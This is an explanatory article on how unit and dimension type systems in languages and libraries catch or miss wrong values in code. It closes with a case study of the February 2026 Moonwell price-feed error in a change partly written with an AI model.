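# Can unit and dimension types catch wrong values in AI-written code?

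## What makes a value in code semantically wrong?

A value in a program is semantically wrong when the program accepts and uses it even though it represents the wrong thing. For example, a calculation that needs metres may receive feet, or a service that keeps its accounts in dollars may read a price in ether, a cryptocurrency, and treat it as dollars. Unlike a syntax error, such as a missing bracket, a semantically wrong value doesn't prevent the program from compiling (being translated into a form the machine can run). The program may well pass its tests too, and then compute a wrong answer from an input that looked fine.

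Unit and dimension types, one proposed defence, attach a meaning such as "metres" or "dollars" to each number in a program, and a checking tool then rejects arithmetic that mixes the meanings. The idea is decades old. In *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion*, Allen (2026) traces part of the mathematics to a 1978 paper by Karr and Loveman. AI systems now write a large share of new code and its settings, and it is unclear how many of their wrong values this technique would stop.

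### What an ordinary type checker does

A type is a set of values and the operations that make sense on them. A program can multiply two whole numbers or join two pieces of text, but multiplying a name by a date makes no sense. A type checker assigns a type to every expression in a program and reports any operation whose inputs have the wrong type. Many languages run this check before the program starts, so the programmer sees the error before a customer does.

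Most languages, however, sort numbers only by how the machine stores them. A whole number is an "integer"; a number with a fractional part is often a "double". Metres, dollars and kilograms can all be doubles, and the checker accepts any of them wherever the program calls for a double. *Interpreted Formalisms for Configurations* (Tang, Sullivan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an altitude in metres above the ground, stored as a plain integer named `alt`. The unit and the reference point exist only in a comment, which the compiler skips. It would accept -1 as a height above ground and let the program add the altitude to another integer that holds feet.

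*Osprey* (Jiang and Su, 2006) includes a 24-line C program that computes the energy of an electron after it has crossed a slab of material. The program contains two mistakes. One function returns the reciprocal of the correct quantity, and a later line passes the exponential function a number that still has a unit, where the physics requires a pure number. The standard C checker finds neither mistake because every variable involved is a double, so the program breaks no rule of C.

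Configuration files, which hold settings that operators change without touching the code, such as time limits, sizes and prices, often get even less checking. Erlandson (2019), in *preventing configuration errors with unit types*, looks at the settings of Apache Kafka, a widely used system for passing messages between programs. The line `log.retention.hours=24` makes Kafka keep its records for a day. Someone thinking in seconds might enter 86400, which Kafka would also accept. The retention time would then be nearly ten years, 3,600 times too long, and a disk would quite likely fill up a couple of weeks later. The word "hours" in the setting's name helps a careful reader but doesn't prevent the mistake. Erlandson admits to having divided instead of multiplied while writing the post's sample code for converting hours to seconds.

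### Dimensions, units and labels

The *dimension* of a number is the kind of quantity it measures, such as a length, a time or an amount of one currency. A *unit* is an agreed amount used to measure a dimension, such as the metre or the foot for length. ISO's *Quantities and units*, a chapter of the international vocabulary of measurement, defines physical dimensions in terms of seven base quantities, including length, mass and time. Speed, for example, is length divided by time.

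Money is not one of the seven base dimensions, but software needs it, and the sensible extension is to make each currency its own dimension. Two units of the same dimension have a fixed conversion rate. An hour is always 3,600 seconds, and a dollar is always 100 cents. The rate between ether and dollars changes throughout the day, so a program has to treat them as different dimensions until it looks up the current rate.

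A *unit type* records the unit or dimension of a number, so that a checker can apply the algebra of units and reject a sum whose terms don't match. A *semantic type* records a meaning beyond the unit, such as whether a dollar amount includes tax. Both depend on *labels*, which are the units or meanings that a person, tool or AI system assigns to variables, settings fields or literals (numbers typed directly into the code). In Jiang and Su's system, the programmer writes `$meter` before a variable's declaration, and the checker works out the consequences for the rest of the program.

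Most numbers reach a program without labels. A *boundary* is a point where a number enters or leaves typed code, such as a file, a form, a network message, or a *price feed* (also called an oracle), a service that reports an asset's price to a program. Any label the code gives a bare number at a boundary is an assumption about what the sender meant.

### Four classes of wrong value

Take an invented service that lends dollars against deposits of a crypto token. Its configuration has four settings:

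```
request_timeout = 30        # seconds to wait for a reply
memory_limit    = 512       # mebibytes the program may use
loan_fee        = 2.50      # dollars, before tax
token_price     = 2100.00   # dollars per token
```

All four numbers are right, and the text after each `#` is a comment for human readers. Now suppose an engineer or an AI system replaces each number with a wrong one.

| Setting | Correct | Entered | The mistake | Class |
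|---|---|---|---|---|
| `token_price` | 2100.00 | 1.05 | A price in ether, not dollars | Dimension error |
| `request_timeout` | 30 | 30000 | Milliseconds in a field that holds seconds | Scale error |
| `loan_fee` | 2.50 | 3.00 | A fee that already includes 20% tax | Kind error |
| `memory_limit` | 512 | 64 | The right unit and meaning, far too little memory | Magnitude error |

An ordinary type checker accepts every one of these entries.

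A *dimension error* puts a value of one dimension where the program needs another. If ether trades at $2,000, a token worth $2,100 is worth 1.05 ether. A lending service that mistakes this figure for a dollar price will value the token at $1.05, and well-secured loans will appear to have almost no collateral. The crypto lending service Moonwell lost money through this kind of error in a price feed. A unit type can catch the error because dollars per token and ether per token are different types.

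A *scale error* has the right dimension but the wrong unit or multiplier. With 30000 in the timeout field, the service will wait eight hours and twenty minutes for a reply. Allen cites an equation in the Weather Research and Forecasting model that converted grams to micrograms by multiplying by 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁶, which made the result too small by a factor of a trillion.

Unit types can catch scale errors too, if they record units. A type that records only "time" doesn't distinguish seconds from milliseconds, so it lets the wrong timeout through. Designs that do record units differ in how they handle a mismatch. In Allen's calculus, adding metres to feet is a type error, and the programmer has to write out the conversion. Erlandson's coulomb, a Scala library, converts automatically. It loads a setting of "24 hour" into a variable that holds seconds as 86,400, and raises an error only when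 the dimensions differ, such as when the code tries to read that setting in bytes.

A value with a *kind error* has the right unit but the wrong meaning. The invented service adds 20% tax to a fee that already includes it, so it charges the customer $3.60 instead of $3.00. A unit type does not catch this, because the fees with and without tax are both in dollars. Similarly, in physics, torque and energy are both a force multiplied by a distance, but by convention they are different kinds of quantity. According to the JCGM, the international committee behind the measurement vocabulary, quantities of different dimensions are always of different kinds, but quantities that share a dimension may or may not be of the same kind. Unit types are especially weak at separating pure numbers. ISO gives a count of things and a mass fraction the same dimension, one, so a unit type that follows this scheme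 cannot distinguish a number of retries from a fee rate.

Catching kind errors requires semantic types, and someone has to decide which meanings to separate. The measurement vocabulary offers limited guidance. ISO calls the division into kinds "to some extent arbitrary" and puts diameter and circumference in the same kind, length, although a program that swaps them is wrong by a factor of pi. "Kind error" therefore covers any mix-up of meanings within one unit here, which is broader than a metrologist's use of the term.

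The last kind is the *magnitude error*, which has the right unit and the right meaning but the wrong number. A memory limit of 64 mebibytes is valid, but the service crashes on its first large job. In *Rethinking Software Misconfigurations in the Real World*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) collected 772 configuration failures from online forums and support channels. In one of them, a system ran out of memory on a large dataset because its `memory_limit` was very low. They point out that an older classification had no proper place for this failure because the value was legal. In *Automated Reasoning and Detection of Specious Configuration in Large Systems*, Hu, Huang and Huang (2020) call a valid setting that leads to unexpectedly poor performance "specious", and observe that even careful administrators may not foresee the problem.

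Neither a unit type nor a semantic type catches a magnitude error, because the number has the right unit and meaning and only its size is wrong. Additional rules about permitted values can catch some extreme values. Tang and colleagues wrote such rules for Hadoop, a system for processing large datasets, and combined them with units in what they call real-world types. One rule requires a buffer size to be an exact multiple of the machine's memory page, which is 4,096 bytes in their example, so a buffer of 65,536 bytes passes and one of 65,000 does not. Another forbids a program's starting memory from exceeding its maximum. Rules like these help where documentation or hardware sets a hard limit. They would do little to catch the error in the invented service, because 64 mebibytes is positive and an exact multiple of 4,096 bytes, and recognizing it as wrong requires knowing how much memory the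 service needs.

The class of a wrong value depends partly on what the person who wrote it had in mind. An engineer who enters 30000 for a timeout measured in seconds because she is thinking in milliseconds makes a scale error. If she believes that about eight hours is a reasonable time to wait, the same value is a magnitude error, and no unit type would have caught it. Because the code is identical in both cases, any count of wrong values by class involves some guessing about intent.

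Detection "in principle" also assumes that the label is correct. If the code that loads the settings wrongly labels a bare 30000 as seconds, all later arithmetic is consistent and the checker reports nothing. Writing the unit next to the number helps, but people get units wrong as well. Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, lets operators write memory sizes with a suffix, so that `129M` and `123Mi` are roughly the same amount. A lower-case `m` means a thousandth, so an operator who types `400m`, presumably meaning megabytes, has asked for 0.4 bytes. The documentation warns readers to watch the case of the suffixes, but the notation does not prevent the mistake.

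### Recall, precision and false alarms

A checker's *recall* is the share of real errors that it reports, and its *precision* is the share of its reports that are real errors. A *false alarm* is a report on code that is correct or does what its author intended. Suppose a set of programs contains 20 wrong values, and a checker issues 15 reports, of which 12 are right. Its recall is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and its precision is 12 out of 15, or 80%. The other three reports are false alarms.

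Recall depends heavily on which errors are counted, so the mix of errors matters as much as the quality of the checker in deciding whether unit types are worth using. Jiang and Su describe their checker as sound, apart from certain unsafe features of C, meaning that if it finds no unit errors in a program, the program has none. That amounts to 100% recall on unit errors. But if 15 of the 20 wrong values in the example were magnitude errors, even a perfect unit checker could find at most five, or 25% of all the wrong values.

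### Why plausible values matter more when AI writes the code

People made these mistakes long before AI systems wrote code. Allen cites a 2017 study in which a simple detector found inconsistent physical units in 11% of 213 open-source robotics systems. Programmers have traditionally relied on a colleague's review to catch wrong numbers, but review has never reliably caught plausible ones. The line `request_timeout = 30000` looks normal, and a reviewer can fault it only by knowing or looking up that the field is in seconds. Tests may not help much either, because an AI system that writes both the code and the test can make the same unit mistake in both, and the test will pass.

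Human review has meanwhile become less thorough, at least at the one company for which there is a detailed record. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. Over that period, the share of pull requests (proposed code changes) that the firm labelled as AI-authored rose from almost nothing to about 90%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. Approvals without any comment held steady at around half, and each reviewer handled about twice as many changes as before. Automated reviewers made up for much of the decline in human review.

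The firm was unusually keen on AI, so its figures are probably at the far end of the range. The share of changes that developers later reverted also stayed flat, which is evidence against a simple collapse in quality, but developers revert a change for an error only if somebody notices it. The cases that Liu and colleagues gathered have the same limit, because each began with a user who knew that something was wrong. Even so, the software gave too little feedback in 112 of the 772 cases. He and colleagues did not count wrong values, so we can't tell from their study whether more of them now get through. Still, probably few of the reviewers who approved changes without comment checked whether a timeout was in seconds.

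## How does a type checker track units?

A unit checker checks each line of a program as a physics student checks an equation, by working out the unit of each side and comparing the two. This is simplest if every unit is written as a product of base units with exponents. A speed then has the unit m¹·s⁻¹ and a force has the unit m¹·kg¹·s⁻². If the base units always come in the same order, the exponents alone identify the unit. In the order metre, kilogram, second, a speed is (1, 0, −1), a force is (1, 1, −2) and a pure number is (0, 0, 0).

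McKeever (2022) sets out the arithmetic. Multiplying two quantities adds their exponents position by position, so a mass of (0, 1, 0) times an acceleration of (1, 0, −2) gives a force, (1, 1, −2). Division subtracts exponents. A program may add or compare two quantities, or assign one to the other, only if all their exponents agree. A sum keeps those exponents. The order of the units doesn't matter. In the programming language F#, the compiler turns both `kg m s^-2` and `m /s s * kg` into `kg m/s^2`, according to Microsoft's documentation, *Units of Measure*.

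Base units can also be non-physical, so the invented lending service could use the dollar, ether and the token. Its price has the unit dollar¹·token⁻¹. Multiplying the price by a deposit in tokens gives dollars, which the program can compare with a loan in dollars. If someone labels the price as ether per token, the same multiplication gives ether, and the comparison fails the check.

Logarithms and exponentials accept only pure numbers. Zero has to fit every unit. Kennedy (1997) points out in *Relational Parametricity and Units of Measure* that otherwise nobody could write one function that adds up a list of lengths or a list of masses and returns zero for an empty list. The exponents record only the unit, so torque and energy look identical to the checker.

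### Solving for an unknown unit

Labelling every number in a program would be tedious, and most of the labels would be redundant. A checker can work out many of them by treating the missing units as unknowns. Take this line, where `v` has the label m/s, `a` has the label m/s² and `k` has no label:

```
a = v * v / k
```

Write the unit of `k` as mᵖ·s^q. The exponents on the two sides must agree, which gives one equation per base unit:

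```
metres:    1 + 1 - p =  1     so p = 1
seconds:  -1 - 1 - q = -2     so q = 0
```

So `k` is a length in metres. The formula gives the acceleration of an object moving in a circle, and `k` is the radius, but the checker can work out the unit from the two labels alone.

Now suppose that a later line adds `k` to a number of seconds. That line requires p = 0 and q = 1, but no choice of exponents satisfies both lines, so the checker reports an error. It can't determine which line is wrong. The addition may be a mistake, or the first formula may use the wrong variable. In Jiang and Su's electron program, for example, their C checker Osprey reduces the contradiction to "metre = metre² · kilogram⁻¹" and points to line 23, where the program uses a computed length. The faulty formula is on line 15, in another function, so the programmer has to trace the value back to it.

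An equation between units can have one solution, none, or a whole family, as *Dimensional Type Systems and Deterministic Memory Management* (2026) puts it. Kennedy, in *Types for Units-of-Measure in F#*, works through an example of the last case, with two unknown units u and v:

```
u³ · v² = kg⁶
```

In one solution, u is a pure number and v is kg³; in another, u is kg² and v is a pure number. The general solution is u = t⁻² and v = t³·kg³, where t can be any unit. Kennedy's algorithm is a variation on Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations. Because he allows only whole-number exponents, the algorithm can't simply divide by 3 or 2. Instead, it shrinks the exponents step by step, much as Euclid's algorithm finds a common divisor.

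Every other solution is a special case of the one the algorithm returns, so the checker never has to choose between two incompatible interpretations of a function. It keeps the most general one, and later uses of the function narrow it down.

Inference still needs some labels to start from. In a program with none, the equations can always be solved by treating every number as a pure number, so the checker has no error to report. It can still infer the form of a unit. *Learning units-of-measure from scientific code*, by Danish, Allamanis and colleagues, uses the equation for the position of a falling object, x = ½at² + v₀t + x₀. Without labels, their checker works out that the unit of `a` must have the form α/β² for some units α and β. Somebody then has to specify that α is a metre and β is a second.

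Restricting exponents to whole numbers rules out some correct formulas. Electrical engineers do encounter units with fractional exponents, although Kennedy thought that a unit such as kg^½ suggests a poor choice of base units. In a comment on Microsoft's *Units of Measure in F#*, an introduction that Kennedy wrote for the feature's release, a reader reported that F# refused to take the square root of a noise power density in watts per hertz times a resistance in ohms. The formula was correct, but the product has the unit V²·s, so its root has the unit V·s^½, which F# can't express.

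### Functions that work for any unit

A function that squares a number should accept metres, seconds or dollars. If each function had one fixed unit, programmers would need a separate copy for each. Kennedy's system avoids this by letting a type contain a unit variable. In F#, the programmer can write

```
let square (x: float<'u>) = x * x
```

and the compiler infers that the function takes a number in any unit `'u` and returns one in `'u^2`. Computer scientists call such a function *polymorphic* in its units.

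The same inference handles less obvious cases. In one of Kennedy's examples, the programmer writes a function, without stating any units, that estimates the slope of a function f at a point x as (f(x+h) − f(x−h)) / 2h. Because the formula adds x and h, they must share a unit, say u₁. The two values of f share a unit u₂, so the result has the unit u₂/u₁. If f gives a position in metres at a time in seconds, the slope is in metres per second.

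### Kennedy's scaling theorem

An ordinary type error often has a visible consequence, such as a crash when a program calls a number as if it were a function. In *Formalizing an Extensional Semantics for Units-of-Measure*, Kennedy asks what goes wrong at run time in a program with a unit error, and answers "Nothing!" The machine adds two numbers whose units don't match and keeps running.

He therefore defines the error differently. A program is unit-correct if its behaviour stays the same when the units change. For example, a program might print an exclamation mark if x is less than y. If x and y are masses of 1 kg and 2 kg, it prints the mark, and it still does after both are converted to pounds, 2.2 and 4.4. But if y is a time of 2 seconds, the program prints the mark when x is in kilograms, because 1 is less than 2, and prints nothing when x is in pounds, because 2.2 is not. The output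 depends on an arbitrary choice of unit, so the comparison is meaningless.

Kennedy's 1997 theorem connects this idea with the types. One of its consequences concerns any function f that accepts a number in any unit u and returns a number in u². For every positive number k, such a function satisfies

```
f(k·x) = k² · f(x)
```

If the inputs change from kilograms to pounds, each one grows by a factor of 2.2, and the output must grow by a factor of 2.2², or 4.84, because every permitted operation scales consistently. Multiplication multiplies the scale factors. Addition combines only terms with the same unit, which all grow by the same factor. A comparison also has the same unit on both sides, so its result doesn't change and the program takes the same branch. Kennedy's proof extends this argument, operation by operation, to whole programs.

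The equation leaves very little freedom. Set x = 1, and it says that f(k) = k²·f(1) for every positive k. Write c for the number f(1), and the function must be

```
f(x) = c · x²     for every positive x
```

provided it returns an answer at all. On negative inputs the constant may be different, because a function can test the sign of its input by comparing it with zero. Danish, Orchard and Rice (2024), in *Incremental units-of-measure verification*, restate the result with a single constant for all inputs, which is exact only if every input is positive.

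The type thus rules out every form other than c·x², such as x³ or x² + x, but it does not constrain c. The functions x², 3.14·x² and 31.4·x² all have the same type. If an AI system writes the area of a circle as 31.4·r², with a misplaced decimal point, the checker accepts it. It also accepts a kinetic energy formula that omits the ½, or a tax multiplier of 1.02 where the law requires 1.20. Better inference would not catch these errors, because the wrong function scales exactly as the right one does.

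Unit analysis in physics has the same limit. A pendulum's period could depend on its mass, its length, gravity and the angle of the swing. Units alone show that the period doesn't depend on mass and that it equals √(length/gravity) times some function of the angle. For small swings that function is about 2π, but finding that value requires deriving it from mechanics or measuring it.

Types constrain a function even less when it is tied to a particular unit. A function from metres to metres can add 2 metres to its input, which no function that works for every unit could do. It can also divide its input by one metre, apply any formula to the resulting pure number, and multiply the result by one metre, so its type constrains only the unit of the answer. Much business code is like this because it only needs to work in particular units, such as dollars or days.

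The theorem also helps catch mistakes, because it means a bare number can't change a unit. If `x` is in grams, `x / 1000.0` is still in grams, so the checker rejects it where the program needs kilograms. The programmer has to write `x / 1000.0<g/kg>`, which at least shows what the number is for. But F# also accepts `x / 100.0<g/kg>`, which has the same type but the wrong conversion factor.

Kennedy also showed that some useful functions can't have the type one would expect. Nobody can use only addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and comparison to build a square root that works for every unit. A root-finding program starts from a first guess, which for an input in m² must be in metres. Multiplying and dividing numbers in m² produces pure numbers or units such as m⁴ and m⁻², but never metres. The only guess available is zero, which is no use. F# gets around this with a built-in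 square root that halves the unit's exponents.

### Four ways to build the check

**Part of the language.** Kennedy worked out most-general inference for dimensions in his doctoral thesis, and Microsoft put units into F# in 2008. A programmer declares each unit and attaches it to numbers in angle brackets:

```
[<Measure>] type m
[<Measure>] type s
let speed = 100.0<m> / 9.58<s>     // 10.4, in m/s
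let wrong = 100.0<m> + 9.58<s>     // compiler error
```

F# separates seconds from milliseconds if the programmer declares both, but it never converts between them. Adding metres to feet is an error until the programmer writes the conversion, using a factor such as `2.54<cm/inch>`. In his talk on F#, Kennedy reported that automatic conversion was "surprisingly not a big request" among the first users. He wondered whether hidden arithmetic might do harm, since each conversion of a decimal number can introduce rounding.

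The F# compiler removes the units after checking them. The running program contains ordinary numbers and is as fast as one written without units, but it can't print a value's unit or check the unit of a value it receives while running. Adding units to an existing program can be laborious. F# treats a plain `float` as dimensionless, so once a function requires metres, every call to it has to supply metres.

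**A library that the compiler checks.** Languages with flexible enough type systems don't need a new feature. A library can define the types, and the ordinary compiler then enforces them. The C++ library mp-units works this way, and it converts units automatically when the conversion is safe. These two lines are based on the documentation, mp-units' *Value Conversions*:

```
quantity<si::metre, int> a = 5 * km;             // 5000 m
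quantity<si::kilo<si::metre>, int> b = 5 * m;    // compiler error
```

Five metres is 0.005 kilometres, which a whole number can't hold, so the second line would silently turn a distance into zero. A programmer who wants the rounding has to write `force_in(km)`, which a reviewer can search for. Decimal numbers convert freely in both directions. The library also blocks converting kilometres to metres in an 8-bit number, because even one kilometre would exceed its maximum of 127.

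In a money example in the documentation, a second unit equal to 10⁻⁸ of a dollar holds prices as whole numbers, so $12.95 becomes 1,295,000,000. Financial programs often store money this way, and it is easy to forget the factor of 100 million or apply it twice, but here the library applies it. mp-units may eventually become part of C++ itself. *Quantities and units library* (Pusz, Berner and colleagues, 2026) proposes its design for the standard library, and in a 2026 committee poll, 35 of 36 voters backed the direction and one was neutral. The proposal covers only the framework and leaves the definitions of metres and seconds to later papers.

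Rust's uom library takes a slightly different route. It converts every length to a base unit, normally the metre, when the program creates it:

```
let d = Length::new::<kilometer>(5.0);     // stores 5000.0
let t = Time::new::<second>(15.0);
let v: Velocity = d / t;                   // accepted
let e = d + t;                             // compiler error
```

The programmer names a unit when putting a number into the typed code and again when taking it out. Between these two points, all lengths are in metres, so kilometres and metres can't get mixed up. Scale errors can therefore occur only where a number enters or leaves the typed code.

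**A library that checks while the program runs.** Python's Pint is an example:

```
d = 3 * ureg.meter + 4 * ureg.centimeter    # 3.04 metres
e = 3 * ureg.meter + 4 * ureg.second        # error when this line runs
```

Each value holds a number and its unit. McKeever calls this the Quantity pattern and finds it in most unit libraries for popular languages. As the program runs, every operation compares or combines the units as well as the numbers. This slows the program and catches a mistake only if the faulty line runs, so an error in code that handles a rare failure may go unnoticed until that failure occurs. McKeever also notes that many of these libraries let a variable change dimension partway through a program, for example from a length to a time.

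A run-time library such as Pint can handle units that nobody knows in advance. If a user types "24 hour" into a form, Pint can read the unit from the text and convert it. F#'s unit types can't do this because the compiler erases them before the program runs.

**A separate tool.** The fourth approach leaves the language alone and puts the labels where the compiler ignores them. CamFort, the tool of Danish and colleagues, reads them from specially marked comments in Fortran:

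```
!= unit metre / sec :: v0
real, parameter :: v0 = 20
```

In the falling-object program, CamFort suggests which three of the five variables to label. It infers from those labels that x₀ is in metres and t in seconds, and it can write the missing comments into the file. Unlike F#, it collects the equations from a whole module before it solves them. This lets a function with no labels get its unit from the code that calls it, and lets programmers label an old program a little at a time. For large programs, CamFort stores each module's inferred units in a file so that it doesn't have to solve everything at once.

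CamFort and Osprey are separate tools that report problems without changing the program, so they never convert units. But Osprey can check a conversion that the programmer has written. In the line `mm = inch*($f)25.4`, `$f` marks 25.4 as a conversion factor. Osprey then solves eight equations for each line, seven for the exponents of the base units and one for the factor. If the programmer had typed 2.54, the equation for the factor would have no solution. This closes part of the gap that Kennedy's theorem leaves open, but only for marked constants with a known correct value.

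| Tool | When it checks | Metres plus feet | Metres plus seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| F# | Before the program runs | Error; programmer writes the conversion | Error |
| mp-units (C++) | Before the program runs | Converts if the number type can hold the result | Error |
| uom (Rust) | Before the program runs | Converts both to the base unit on creation | Error |
| Pint (Python) | When the line runs | Converts | Error |
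| Osprey (C), CamFort (Fortran) | In a separate analysis | Error; programmer writes the conversion | Error |

All of these designs stop dimension errors between correctly labelled numbers, but they differ more on scale errors. A tool that only rejects mismatched units makes the author, human or AI, write the conversion factor, and the author may get the number wrong or divide instead of multiplying. If the factor has its own unit, as in F#, the type checker catches the wrong operation but not a wrong number. Automatic conversion takes the factor from a table shared by all users of the library, so someone is likely to notice a mistake there quickly. This seems the safer design for code with frequent conversions, especially when the library rejects automatic conversions that would lose digits, as mp-units does.

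### A label is an assertion

These tools all rely on the programmer to state units correctly. When a programmer writes `55.0<miles/hour>`, the compiler assumes that the number is a speed in miles per hour. It then checks whether that unit is consistent with the other units stated in the program.

In F#, attaching a label to a number from outside takes one multiplication. Microsoft's documentation shows a program that asks the user for a temperature in Fahrenheit, reads a bare number and multiplies it by `1.0<degF>`. A user who types 32, thinking in Celsius, gets an answer of 0 degrees Celsius, and no type error. A lending service could do the same with a price feed:

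```
let price = feedValue * 1.0<usd/token>
```

If the feed sends ether per token, the false label goes unnoticed, just like the one that turned a timeout of 30000 into seconds.

A type checker catches a false unit label only if it conflicts with another label. In the formula a = v·v/k, with `v` in metres per second and `a` in metres per second squared, the checker reports an error if `k` is labelled as feet, but not if `k` is labelled as metres and its value came from a table in feet. Labels inside a long calculation tend to be combined with other labels, so the checker has a fair chance of catching a mistake there. It is less likely to catch a false label on a number that has just entered the program, because there is usually no other label to contradict it.

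Kennedy's early users asked for a way to assert the units of values from external code. He wanted it to be "controlled" and "not a general cast mechanism", meaning that programmers should not be able to relabel values at will. F# has explicit functions for attaching units where it exchanges data with other code. These functions make the assertions easy to find, so they are a good place for a reviewer with limited time to start.

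### Conversion and design-time checking in 2026

Under Kennedy's scaling theorem, no program can depend on the size of a metre. Converting metres to feet does depend on it, because the conversion factor is the size of a metre divided by the size of a foot. The mathematical systems with a scaling theorem therefore left out conversion, while practical libraries supported conversion but had no such theorem. Allen's calculus combines conversion with a scaling theorem.

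In the calculus, `x in ft` converts x to feet, and is legal only if x is already a length. Allen proves two versions of the scaling result. A program without conversions keeps Kennedy's guarantee that its behaviour stays the same when the size of any unit changes. Conversions limit this guarantee to changes that scale all units of a dimension together. If the metre doubles, the foot and the yard must double too, so that the factors between them stay the same. Allen also shows that this condition can't be any weaker. Both results exclude programs that build a quantity by naming a unit directly, such as "one metre", because their behaviour can depend on the unit's size. The proof checker Lean has verified all the proofs.

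Allen's checker also checks the conversion table itself, which is more useful for catching wrong values. Suppose a library declares that a yard is 3 feet, a foot is 0.3048 metres and a yard is 0.9 metres. Converted through feet, a yard is 0.9144 metres, so the declarations contradict each other by a factor of 1.016. If a library just picked one conversion route, its answer would depend on which route it picked. Allen's checker rejects the table instead. It also rejects a table that declares metres and feet as lengths but gives no factor between them.

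This check compares one declaration with another, so it has the same weakness as labels. A table whose only entry is "1 foot = 0.3084 metres", with two digits swapped, is consistent. The check can catch such an error only if the table includes redundant factors, preferably from a different source.

A second procedure checks whether mistakes in the table could affect a program's answer. Converting metres to feet and back multiplies by a factor and then divides by it, so a wrong factor cancels out, but it doesn't cancel if the program converts only one way. For a program whose inputs and outputs are plain numbers or arrays of them, the procedure either shows that no wrong factor can change the answer, identifies the ratio through which an error would affect the answer, or is inconclusive. A reviewer could use the second result as a list of factors worth looking up.

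Allen's system is not yet ready for everyday use. Its language has no recursion, so it can't express calculations that repeat until they reach an answer. The programmer also has to annotate everything, because the checker doesn't infer types as F# does. Unit conversion makes inference harder, because `x in ft` shows that x is a length but not which unit it is in. It is still an open question whether there is always a most general type to infer.

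*Decidable By Construction* (Haynes, 2026) focuses on when units are checked and how long they persist. The compiler for Haynes's language, Clef, checks units as the programmer edits and again when it builds the program. For a function that multiplies mass by velocity to get momentum, it infers the result's unit without an annotation. It accepts a force minus a mass times an acceleration (F − m·a), but rejects the expression if a velocity replaces the acceleration. So far this is Kennedy's inference with faster feedback, which may suit an AI system that writes and corrects code in a loop.

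The larger difference is that, after the check, F# discards units early in compilation, while the design for Clef keeps them as the compiler chooses how to store each number. Clef's design also attaches units to a contract for data passing between programs, so that the sender and the receiver must agree on what a number means. Haynes supports this with a conditional proof and worked examples. The contract could prevent a mix-up between two services that one team builds with the same compiler, but it does not cover a configuration file that an operator edits by hand or another company's price feed that sends numbers without units.

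## Can units protect configuration values such as the Moonwell price feed?

On 15 February 2026 Moonwell, a service that lends crypto tokens against deposits of other tokens, changed the price feeds behind its main markets. For one token, the new configuration used a price in ether as a price in dollars. Unit types are designed to reject this mix-up, but they would have prevented the loss only if somebody had first given the feed's price its correct unit. The mistake was choosing the wrong feed, and the feed returns a number without a unit.

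### The loss of February 2026

Holders of Moonwell's token vote on changes to its code and settings. The February change, proposal MIP-X43, put a new contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) between Moonwell and its price feeds from Chainlink, a network that publishes asset prices for other programs to read. The aim was for Moonwell to earn part of the money that traders make by acting first on a new price. Rekt's *Moonwell*, an account on a site that covers crypto losses, describes the change as a routine upgrade that passed with 99.1% of the vote and took effect at 18:01 UTC.

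One of the tokens was cbETH, or Coinbase Wrapped Staked ETH, which represents ether that earns rewards for helping to run the Ethereum network. The rewards build up, and by February one cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether, or roughly $2,200. To get the dollar price, a program multiplies the cbETH/ETH exchange rate by the dollar price of ether. In its post-mortem, which Protos quotes in *DeFi, meet Claude*, Moonwell explained that its oracle "used only the raw cbETH/ETH exchange rate". The oracle therefore valued cbETH at $1.12 instead of about $2,200.

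Lending services like Moonwell protect themselves through liquidation. When a borrower's collateral (the deposit behind the loan) becomes worth too little, anyone may repay part of the loan and take collateral in return at a discount, and traders run bots to do this quickly. CoinDesk reported in *Moonwell's $1.12 nightmare* (2026) that, while the false price was in place, a bot could repay about a dollar of debt and receive a whole cbETH. For example, a borrower might have deposited 10 cbETH, worth $22,000, and borrowed $10,000. At the false price of $1.12 per token, her deposit is worth $11.20, so a bot can repay about $11 and take all ten tokens. She still owes $9,989 with no collateral behind it, and Moonwell bears the loss if she doesn't pay.

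Bots seized 1,096 cbETH, worth $2.44 million according to Anthias Labs, Moonwell's risk manager. Other users exploited the price by putting up a small deposit, borrowing cbETH valued at $1.12 each, and keeping it. According to Rekt's breakdown, $1.03 million of the $1.78 million in bad debt is in cbETH, and the rest is in ten other assets.

Anthias noticed within four minutes and cut the cbETH borrowing limit to 0.01, which stopped the cheap loans. Liquidations continued because changing the price feed required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days. CoinDesk says the error lasted only minutes, which fits the borrowing but not the liquidations. Moonwell's later compensation plan covers liquidations up to 18 February and puts the net losses of 181 borrowers at $2.68 million, according to The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance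 shake-up on Base* (2026). At the plan's price of $2,200 per token, the 1,096 cbETH in the first count are worth only $2.41 million, so bots probably took more tokens afterwards. The borrowers' losses partly overlap with the bad debt, since a borrower who has lost her collateral may keep the money she borrowed, so adding the two figures would overstate the damage.

### How far was the AI to blame?

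The code for MIP-X43 was added through pull request 578, and a commit message listed Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, as co-author. Krum Pashov, a security auditor, drew attention to this in posts, the first of which began, "Claude Opus 4.6 wrote vulnerable code, leading to a smart contract exploit" (reproduced by ForkLog). The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents also has an entry for the loss, titled *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell*, though according to the entry's text, which is itself AI-generated, a human developer could have made the mistake.

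Pashov later came to a similar view. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*, he said that even senior developers could have made this error, and he criticized Moonwell for testing too little.

The published details fit his second position better than his first. Rekt lists Claude's edits: stricter validation of a number, a guard against deploying the same oracle twice, the removal of an unused import, and a test that a price is greater than zero. None of them selects a feed, so Rekt's conclusion that "The AI made the error" goes further than its own list. A co-author line shows that the model contributed to a commit, but not who chose the feed's address. Claude did work on the change without flagging the problem. The human reviewers also missed it, as did GitHub's Copilot, an AI reviewer that left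 four comments on the four changed files.

The test for a positive price catches a feed that returns zero or a negative number, but it accepts 1.12. Whoever thought of the test considered what could go wrong with a price but didn't ask which currency the price was in.

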